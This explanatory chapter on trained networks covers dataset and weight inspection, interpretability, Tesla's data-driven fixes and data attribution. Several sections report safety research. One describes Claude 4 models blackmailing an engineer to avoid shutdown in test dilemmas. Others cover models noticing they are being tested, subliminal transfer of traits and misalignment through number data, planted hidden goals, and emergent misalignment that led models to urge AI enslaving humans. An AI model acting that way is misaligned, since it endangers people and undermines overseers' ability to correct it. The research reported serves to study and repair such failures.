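Partial requirements are still worth proving. A bank can require that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers an applicant's credit score. A proof of this would cover every applicant, including future applicants unlike anyone in the bank's records. It would not show that the scores are accurate. For that, the bank would still depend on its examples and on tests with recent applicants.

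## Reading the dataset and the weights

Someone who reads the airline's refund program can find the 24-hour limit without running any tests. Critics of Software 2.0 object that a trained network can't be read this way. But a reviewer can read the dataset and the weights, which Karpathy compares to source code and a compiled binary. The two are hard to read for different reasons.

### Datasets too large to read

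Each example in a dataset is usually easy to read. A person can look through the photograph sorter's several thousand pictures in an afternoon. Google tested its translation network on a public collection of about 36 million sentence pairs, which would take one person about fifty years of full-time work to read at ten seconds a pair. The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models, would take one person about a thousand years to read without sleep.

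Programmers search a large codebase for the part they need rather than reading all of it. A reviewer can treat data the same way by searching for words, counting labels and checking random samples. If 300 randomly chosen sentence pairs contain no faults, the 3/n rule puts the share of faulty pairs below about 1 percent. That could still be nearly 360,000 of the 36 million pairs.

Other faults, such as too many photographs of cats on sofas, lie in the dataset as a whole rather than in any one image. A reviewer can check for this one by counting the sofas, but must first suspect that sofas matter.

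### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

More time and more suspicions would help with all of this, but they would have helped much less with the dataset described in *Subliminal Learning* (Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature*). The researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed every reply that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format. The researchers then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl much more often than before. A control student, trained on numbers from a model without the instruction, did not.

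Cloud's team also passed on preferences through computer code, and misaligned behaviour through numbers and written reasoning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with 10,000 lists per student and extended it to politicians. In their most extreme case, a Qwen model trained on data from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control student.

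A reviewer can see almost no sign of a teacher's trait in the numbers it generates. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick the right one 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud's team had asked other language models to find the trait in the data, and that those models failed too. Even a method that traced a student's fondness for owls to the right training examples would return only lists of numbers.

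Hadley and Gultepe's experiment suggests that the link between owls and particular numbers is largely an accident of the weights that teacher and student share, which would explain why nobody can see it. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the link depended on meaning, as it would if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have drowned it out. Instead, the student's shift towards the teacher's animal became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times in another.

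### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud's team found that the trait did not pass between models with unrelated starting weights, and they had a mathematical argument for why a shared start should help. Its core is short. Let the student's weights be w and the teacher's be w + d, where d is the small change that makes the teacher love owls. Take any input, such as a list of numbers, and let g be the rates at which the model's output changes with each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about g·d, which means each rate times the matching change, added up. With squared loss and step size η, one training step on this input moves the student's weights by

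2η (g·d) g

To see how far this step goes in the direction of d, take its product with d:

2η (g·d)²

Because a square is never negative, every example, whatever it is about, pushes the student towards the teacher's change or sideways, but never away from it. A student with different starting weights has different rates, so the expression is no longer a square and an example can push the student towards the teacher's change or away from it. The argument assumes that someone made the teacher by changing its weights slightly. In many of the experiments, the researchers made the teacher by giving it an instruction instead, and there the argument is only suggestive.

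Later work treats the condition as a matter of degree. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of teacher–student pairs on small models, mostly from the Pythia family. They measured how often a student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control student was, and how much its probability of naming the animal had risen in those cases.

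| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

All five rows are well above chance, so a shared start is not necessary, but it makes a large difference when the student learns from finished lists. Developers can also train a student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a model.

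Their work also affects the evidence on random seeds. Some of the PolyPythias models, which van der Wal and colleagues released as having different starting weights, turned out to have the same ones. Those training runs may therefore agree partly because they started from the same weights.

Researchers still disagree about how much this should worry developers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments with Qwen, the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In one setup, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent when the test used the same system prompt as the training,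 but only to 12.9 percent when the test left it out. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while fine-tuning all the weights of a small model, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong. Still, the effect is fragile. In tests by van der Weijden and colleagues, it was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal.

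A student can also change in ways that its answers do not show. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained 56 students on numbers alone and examined their internal representations of unrelated images. In 53 of them, these representations had moved closer to the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher hated owls and its students never named the owl as their favourite.

### Using the model to read its data

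If the signal depends on the model's weights, the model may be able to decode it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) keep the weights fixed and search for the instruction that makes the dataset most likely, because the teacher's numbers are most probable under the instruction that produced them. Their method, SALVE, first trains a "soft prompt", a string of numbers that takes the place of an instruction, and then asks the model to describe it in words. SALVE builds this description sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

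SALVE recovered 20 instructions from number lists generated by teacher models that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the right animal. One described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Seven older search methods that did not ask the model to describe a soft prompt scored 0 out of 20. SALVE also recovered the trait from some datasets that had not changed the student.

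This result weakens the claim that such data is undetectable. The main test was favourable because the whole dataset came from one teacher with one short instruction, and the researchers used the same model to decode it. Hu and colleagues also got results on real preference data, and with a different model, when they had selected the data to encode a trait. Detection is harder for a company that mixes text from many unknown sources.

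The experiments also show that Karpathy's analogy is incomplete for fine-tuned networks, whose source code includes the starting weights as well as the dataset and architecture. Training on the same file of numbers gives one model a preference for owls but has little or no effect on another. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a similar problem in ordinary software, in which a compiler secretly added a back door to a login program. The login program's source code was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the back door. Thompson had to plant his back door on purpose, but a preference can pass from a teacher model to its student without anyone intending it.

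### Why weights are harder to read than code

A reviewer who gives up on the dataset can open the file of weights and will find millions of numbers like −0.0312, 0.1874, and 0.0029. A line in the refund program, by contrast, might compare a variable called "hours" with 24. The variable's name shows what the 24 is for, and a comment beside it may record who chose it.

Compilers usually strip out names and comments too, but security researchers can still read binaries because the steps remain separate. The comparison with 24 is still a single instruction. In the photograph sorter, every picture goes through the same multiplications, and the difference between looking for ears and looking for sofas lies entirely in the sizes of the numbers. The positions of the numbers don't help either, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, produces a different file that computes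 exactly the same thing.

It would be easier if each unit stood for one thing. Usually it does not, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the likely reason. A network has more concepts to represent than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units, an arrangement called superposition. Two numbers are enough to show how three concepts can share a space:

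| Concept in the picture | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Sofa | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Curtain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a sofa, a unit in the next layer multiplies the first number by −0.5 and the second by 0.87, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. A sofa alone gives about 1. A cat or a curtain alone gives about −0.5, which becomes zero. The scheme works well as long as the concepts seldom appear together. A picture with both a sofa and a curtain produces (−1, 0), and the sofa and curtain detectors each give only 0.5. A reviewer who looks only at the first number finds that all three concepts affect it.

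### A network that adds by turning a dial

For some small networks, researchers have nevertheless worked out the program. The best-known case is a network for modular addition, which is addition on a dial. With 113 marks on the dial, numbered from 0 to 112, 55 + 71 makes 126, which is one full turn and 13 more, so the answer is 13. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. A programmer would write the whole program as (a + b) % 113. The network was never given that rule and found a method of its own:

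1. It turns each input number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It combines the two angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, the largest possible value, when c is the right answer.
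4. It adds up these values for five frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

With only one frequency, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. For 55 + 71 and a frequency of 14, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998. The network also uses frequencies 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores about 1.4.

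Nanda and colleagues found the network's method by noticing that the weights and the units' outputs rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, showed that the first layer made significant use of only six frequencies, and later layers used five of those. To test whether the waves were a coincidence, the researchers removed frequencies from the output. Performance got much worse when they removed any one of the five, but the loss fell by 70 percent when they kept those five and removed everything else. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the main layer with formulas built from sines and cosines, without changing the network's accuracy.

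Early in training, the network memorized its examples, scoring 100 percent on them and poorly on all other pairs. Its test results hardly changed for thousands of passes through the data, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent, a pattern known as grokking. Reading the weights showed that the trigonometric method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, before the test results improved. The network lost what it had memorized only after the method was in place. A penalty on large weights drove the change, because the general rule needed smaller weights than the memorized answers did. The same kind of penalty did not help in the case of the cat in the garden.

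However, a developer could not have used this measure as an early warning, because Nanda and colleagues had to know the five frequencies before they could track their growth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that researchers typically work out such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier versions.

The 2023 analysis also left a gap, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. It described the waves entering and leaving the main layer, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues explained this step for a slightly different network, which does the same kind of sum by a different method. In that network, each unit acts as a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, which gives the required wave. This let them prove limits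 on the layer's error from its weights, without running it on every input. The second paper came nearly two years after the first, for a task that a programmer can write in a single line.

### Compiling a readable program into weights

Another difficulty is that a researcher who proposes an explanation of a trained network has no known correct answer to check it against. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by starting with a known program. Tracr is a literal compiler that takes a program in RASP, a small language designed around what transformers can compute, and produces weights that carry it out.

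One program compiled with Tracr computes what fraction of the letters so far are an x. Tracr draws the program as a graph of operations, works out which values each variable can take, and turns each operation into a small block of weights. It then arranges the blocks in layers, gives every variable its own space, and writes out the final weights. The network passes 14 numbers from layer to layer for each letter. Twelve describe the input, one marks whether the letter is an x, and one holds the fraction. Every number is labeled, so researchers can check whether an interpretability tool correctly identifies what the network represents.

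Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, and Lindner and colleagues regard them as a minimum test for an interpretability tool. Even a little training makes them less tidy. When they compressed a compiled sorting program by training it to work in fewer dimensions, it still sorted almost perfectly, but its intermediate results no longer matched the original's, even though the loss penalized such differences. The original program marked each item's position by switching on one of several numbers, while the compressed version seems to have stored the position as the size of a single number. An engineer who relied on the original source code would have been wrong about how the compressed version worked.

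### How much of a large model researchers can explain

Large language models have no source program to check against, and their tasks are much less well defined than addition. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing. They train a second set of units, called features, to reproduce what the model's own units compute. Only a small fraction of the features is active at any time, and many correspond to something a person can name. For a given prompt, the researchers then graph which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

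In one example, the model has to complete an acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group" and has already written the N. The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating features for their first letters, which lead to "DAG". To check such graphs, the researchers strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the later ones respond as predicted, which they mostly do.

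The method leaves much unexplained. When the features fully replaced the original units in a small 18-layer model, the result chose the same next word as the original on 50 percent of test prompts, which excluded easy prompts and those the original got wrong. Two programs can give the same answer by different steps, so this does not mean that the researchers understood half of the model. For a single prompt, they put the missing part back as "error" terms that nobody can interpret. They then cut the graph to a tenth of its size, which loses about 20 percent of the behaviour it explained and still leaves hundreds of features. The method also takes as given the attention mechanism, which selects which earlier words to use. The word "National" probably affects the acronym through attention, so the graph hardly shows that word's role.

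OpenAI tried to make the model itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, up to 999 in every 1,000. The part of the network that performed a given simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of equal ability. One such part, which determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 components and 9 connections.

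Another part counts how deeply lists are nested. It averages over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. The previous tests of trained networks lacked this kind of knowledge, which helps a tester choose which unfamiliar inputs to try.

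Each of the three explanations took about a day of a researcher's work, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues concluded that they could not train a leading model in this way or use the method to explain one fully. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reported that many of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of the ordinary models people use.

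Some researchers have lowered their aims accordingly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from late 2025, Neel Nanda explained why his team had turned to narrower questions with a measurable benefit for safety. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. Researchers there found internal signals associated with detecting a test and suppressed them to see whether the model would behave worse. It sometimes did, which answered a useful question without requiring them to read most of the program.

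*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that, as of November 2026, the most complete demonstration of how to follow a mechanism through training was still in small networks that grok. None of these works gives a figure for how much of a current leading model's behaviour anyone can explain.

### The argument that AI systems are grown

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make unreadable weights part of a much larger argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted", a phrase Lawfare quotes in its review. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not choose the values or know what each one does. The procedure selects for behaviour in training, and many different goals can produce the same training behaviour. To learn which goal a system has ended up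 with, a developer would have to find it in the weights, which nobody can do.

Soares adds, in Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), that people would get only one attempt with a system much more intelligent than they are. From this the book concludes that loss of control is the default outcome, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) puts it, and that everyone would die. That conclusion also depends on the separate questions of what such a system could do and would choose to do. Only the claim that nobody can check such a system concerns Software 2.0.

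The CoinRun agents support the point about goals, since the researchers had to move the coin to learn which rule the agents followed. The claim about checking is a little too strong. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the researchers had planted that goal, and the teams knew there was something to look for. Nobody has shown that the same methods would find a goal that arose by accident, or could establish that a model has no hidden goal.

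One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that developers can inspect every weight. They can record each number in a network as it runs, repeat the run exactly, or delete a unit and see what changes. Biologists can do nothing close to this with animals, which are literally grown. Anthropic has also published software for tracing circuits in models whose weights are public, though *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the resulting graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Nothing in a network is hidden from its developer in principle, and the modular addition network shows that inspection can sometimes lead to understanding, but this does not establish that anyone can yet understand the goals of a leading model this way. The reply also offers little to outsiders, because the companies with the strongest models keep their weights private.

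A second reply is that nobody understands a large codebase either. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, and no one knows them all, yet much of the world relies on it. This does show that complete understanding by one person is the wrong standard, since it would rule out most ordinary software as well.

But engineers don't need to understand a whole program, because they can answer particular questions about it. Someone who wants to know how Linux checks a password can find the relevant files, read a few hundred lines and ignore the rest. The same is true even of code that a language model wrote last week. Flaws in readable code can still go unnoticed. Heartbleed, which let attackers read data from the memory of web servers, sat in the public source code of a widely used security library for two years before anyone reported it. After that, engineers could identify the missing check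 and add it in a few lines. The answer to the owner's question about sofas is somewhere in the photograph sorter's weights, but engineers can't find it by opening a file and reading the relevant lines.

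## Fixing a fault by changing the examples

Unlike the code behind Heartbleed, a photograph sorter that misses cats in gardens has no faulty line to correct. In 2017 Karpathy wrote that when a network fails in hard or rare cases, programmers fix it "by including more labeled examples of those cases" instead of writing code. He didn't describe how to do this, which is most of the difficulty.

### The repair loop

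Suppose an owner complains that the sorter missed her cat on the lawn. The team's work then goes roughly like this:

1. Reproduce the failure. The team runs the released network on her picture and gets the same low score. It also checks the code around the network. If the phone turned the picture sideways before passing it on, new examples would only hide an ordinary bug. Trying the same cat on a patio, or the same lawn with a different cat, helps to show what causes the failure.
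2. Find similar cases. The team searches its unlabelled pictures for ones that produce similar numbers inside the network. This can go wrong if the faulty network represents a cat on a lawn as little more than a lawn, because the search will then return empty lawns. A second network that matches pictures with text is a useful check.
3. Label them, together with near misses. If every new garden picture contains a cat, "lawn means cat" fits the new examples perfectly, so the team also needs empty gardens and gardens with a fox.
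4. Retrain. Starting again with the enlarged dataset is slow. Fine-tuning on the new pictures alone is quick but can damage what the network already did well, so teams usually mix in some of the old ones.
5. Check the fault and everything else. The garden cats in this test must be ones the network did not train on. The team also compares old and new answers picture by picture, since even a routine update can break answers that used to be right.

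Some old labels may be wrong too. Karpathy imagined a tool that uses the network's loss on each picture to find ones that may be mislabeled. This works best on pictures the network was not trained on, because a large network can memorize a wrong label, which makes the loss on that picture low.

The two-weight model of ears and sofas gives an idea of how many new examples a repair needs. Start from the program that looks only for sofas, with weights (0, 1). Its answer for a cat in the garden is w₁ − w₂ = −1, and it should be 1. If a share α of the training examples now show garden cats, the average loss is

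L = (1 − α)(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + α(w₁ − w₂ − 1)²

The first term is already zero and stays zero. With a step size of 0.25, each training step removes a fraction α of the remaining error on garden cats, so after n steps the answer is

1 − 2(1 − α)ⁿ

If the team adds 20 pictures of garden cats, bringing the dataset to 10,000, α is 0.002 and the answer takes 347 steps to get past zero. If garden cats make up a tenth of the examples, it takes seven steps. The team can therefore speed up the repair by counting each new picture many times, but a larger network may then memorize those 20 pictures and still miss other garden cats.

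In this model the repair has no bad side effects. The answer for a cat on a sofa stays at exactly 1 throughout. But a large network uses the same weights for many purposes, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the rest of its behaviour will stay the same.

### Collecting failures from Tesla's cars

Tesla built this loop on a scale that few other companies could match, because its customers' cars find the similar cases. Its driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. Karpathy explained the process at an investor event in April 2019, using examples such as a bicycle mounted on the back of a car. The network reported two objects, a car and a bicycle, but for driving they count as one. Tesla's labellers marked such cases as a single object, and its engineers collected more pictures like them from the fleet and retrained the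 network.

The cars can't send back everything they record, so small programs called triggers select what to keep, such as moments when the driver brakes hard or a detected object flickers in and out of view. In a June 2021 talk, Karpathy said that his team had used 221 triggers to build a dataset for training a new network to judge distance and speed from cameras alone. The team ran the network silently in customers' cars, collected its mistakes, labelled them and retrained it. After seven rounds, the team had a million clips of about ten seconds each.

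Rare cases can matter a great deal, such as the blue-looking traffic lights and wrongly painted lane lines that Karpathy mentioned in his 2018 talk. But a trigger can only catch a failure that leaves some trace. If a car rolls smoothly past a stop sign and its driver doesn't object, there may be nothing to set off a trigger.

### The 300,000 lines

For years Tesla's networks mostly recognized what was around the car, and handwritten code made many of the decisions about how to drive. Version 12 of FSD replaced much of that code with a network trained on video of people driving. In an August 2023 demonstration reported by InsideEVs, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 "basically none of that". Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* quotes the customer release notes, which describe the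 new network as "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code".

So the number comes from Tesla, and there is no outside count. The release notes are also narrower than Musk's remark, because they cover only city streets. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla's software kept its handwritten driving commands elsewhere until the end of September 2024. According to Tesla Oracle, a trade site, the software that selects training videos for the network runs partly on ordinary code. Tesla's count, like Google Translate's 500 lines, leaves out the code that prepares the examples.

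The switch changed how Tesla fixes a bad decision. Musk said in the same demonstration that if version 12 handles a situation badly, the company supplies more video from good drivers in that situation. Nobody has to label each clip, because the driver's actions serve as the label.

Tesla's handling of stop signs shows the drawback. In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because a feature of FSD let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Programmers had added the feature deliberately, and Tesla switched it off with a software update. In the 2023 demonstration, the car again slowed at a stop sign without halting, but this time there was no feature to switch off. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that according to Tesla's data only 0.5 percent of human drivers stop completely.

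A network that imitates typical drivers will therefore roll through stop signs. Full stops make up only 0.5% of the stop-sign examples, so Tesla would have to give each one 199 times the weight of an ordinary clip to make them count for half (0.5 × 199 = 99.5). Tesla has millions of cars, so this is possible, but the company has to find a very unusual set of drivers to express a rule that the traffic law states in one sentence.

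### What US investigators have looked at

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety in the United States, began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare, fog or dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. A year later the agency opened a second investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations. Some cars had driven into the wrong lane, and in six of the reported crashes, a car using FSD had run a red light.

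Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Maryland. State officials could reproduce the problem there, and the agency noted that Tesla had since taken action to address it. This is a good example of the first step of the repair loop. The agency's account does not establish whether the fix worked at similar intersections elsewhere, or whether Tesla used new examples, since it could instead have changed a map or added a rule.

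Opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect, and a count of incidents without the distance driven can't show whether version 12 is safer than version 11. The public has had to rely largely on volunteers for evidence of the trend. Fortune cites a website where owners log their drives, on which the average distance between critical interventions in city traffic had risen from 21 miles to 40 by January 2025. Owners choose whether to take part, so both figures are rough. If the trend is right, Tesla's loop was working, but the system still needed much improvement. Failures at red lights are particularly awkward for Karpathy's remedy, since Tesla's cars pass an enormous number of traffic lights every day and red lights are therefore not rare in the data.

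### Tracing an answer back to its examples

A programmer who finds a wrong result can step through the code to the line that caused it. The nearest equivalent for a trained network is data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. An example's contribution is how much the output would differ if the network had trained without it.

Retraining once without each example would answer this exactly, but a dataset of 50,000 pictures would need 50,000 training runs. Attribution methods use a shortcut. They give each example i a multiplier that is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the team removes the example. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the output changes as that multiplier grows. Then for any set of examples,

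output without the set ≈ output with all examples − (sum of gᵢ over the set)

The disputed picture that three out of five labellers called a cat is a small test of the formula. With squared loss, a network trained on those five votes alone gives their mean, 0.6. The rate for each vote is (vote − mean) / 5, which is 0.08 for a "cat" and −0.12 for a "not cat". The formula predicts that removing one "not cat" vote will raise the score to 0.72, and the true result is 0.75. If the team removes both, the predicted score is 0.84 and the true one is 1. The formula is a straight-line approximation, so it gets less accurate as the team removes more votes.

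The rates are hard to find for a real network, because an early example affects every later step of training. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates them exactly for a single training run, with the seed and the order of the examples fixed. The method works backwards from the final weights. At each step, it calculates how the examples used there shifted the weights and how that shift affected the output. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the method saves some and recomputes the others as needed.

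They tested the predictions by repeatedly removing a random 1 percent of the training data, retraining, and comparing the actual loss on a test example with the predicted loss. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

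The drawback is that explaining each output takes three to five times as much computing as training the network. For the small classifier, each explanation takes 15 minutes on one graphics processor, but a team with 500 wrong answers to explain would need the equivalent of at least 1,500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computing by tracing a weighted mixture of many outputs in a single backward pass and estimating the individual ones from a few such mixtures. The estimates are much less accurate. On 500 outputs of a similar classifier, the exact method scored 0.91, while the paper's best method scored 0.34 with a tenth as many passes and 0.45 with a fifth as many.

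At these prices, nobody will trace a leading chatbot's answer back through its whole training. But the Gemma experiment shows that it is realistic to trace a smaller model's answer back through a short fine-tuning stage, and many faults come from that stage.

The tests also removed examples at random, whereas a repair team would remove the few that seem most responsible for the fault. Removing those would change the output more, and the straight-line formula may be less reliable for larger changes. Attribution also can't identify examples that are missing from the dataset. If there are no pictures of cats in gardens, the method can show which sofa pictures lowered the score, but someone still has to realize what is missing. *GUILD* (2026) partly addresses this for networks that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. It uses MAGIC to estimate whether giving each recording more or less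 weight would improve performance on the target task, then uses those estimates to guide which data to collect next.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Attribution predicts how a change in the data will affect a chosen output, but the change may also affect outputs that nobody thought to check. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* how large those other effects can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. None of the examples concerned ethics or people.

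The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions, sometimes recommending that AI enslave humans. On eight questions that the researchers chose because they brought the effect out, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Because of that selection, 20 percent is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave with ordinary users.

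In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same kind of insecure code when the user asked for it for an educational purpose, such as a class on security. So the change depended on the user's request as well as the flawed code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds, in its summary of the results, that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one of Alibaba's Qwen models for writing code.

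OpenAI researchers reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 questions in each. All of these datasets caused broad misalignment, but correct advice on the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to catch by reading the data, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

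The researchers then varied the share of bad examples. The model became misaligned when about a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but in the code dataset about three quarters of the examples had to be insecure. A few bad examples in a large clean dataset may therefore have no visible effect, at least in a test like this one.

### Why the change spread

Wang and colleagues found a feature inside the model that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. They propose that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Making a malicious character more prominent is one way to make insecure code more likely, but the model then also expresses that character's opinions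 on many other subjects.

This fits the educational control, because a helpful teacher could also write insecure code for a class. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea more directly by putting the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example and removing it when they tested the model. The model still learned to write insecure code, but gave far fewer malicious answers elsewhere. Tan and colleagues suggest that the added line makes the bad code less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. A similar line that didn't mention any flaw did not reduce the malicious answers.

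The character explanation doesn't easily explain the results from another of their datasets, in which the assistant has unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these examples also caused some misalignment, even though such tastes don't seem evil. Perhaps the model associates odd tastes with odd characters.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions got more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. Rewriting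 datasets in a different format, for example turning medical advice into code that returns the same advice, cut misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

Li and colleagues report the correlation at the layer of each model where it was strongest, which somewhat overstates it, but it held across many layers. A programmer can use it to estimate, before training, which other answers a patch is likely to disturb. Questions that look unrelated to a person may be close together for the network. The two explanations also overlap more than the paper's title suggests, because a change can depend on distance and still work partly through a character.

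Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its malicious answers. Fine-tuning on correct health advice removed this side effect nearly as well but left more of the original fault in place. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

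Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similar quick recovery in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to be enough, and the model then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the bad training worked again. This is a good reason to keep new examples as similar as possible to the old ones in everything except the fault, though a study of one model does not overturn OpenAI's result.

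### When the patch doesn't spread enough

Anthropic had the opposite problem. In a test with fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this by changing the training data.

The researchers first looked for the cause, and the evidence pointed to a gap in the safety training rather than an accidental reward for such behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of plain conversations, while in the test the model worked by itself with software tools. The researchers think that, without relevant examples, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

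The obvious fix, following Karpathy, was to add examples of the failing cases. The team generated tens of thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test, and first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). A token is a word or part of a word.

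| Added training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

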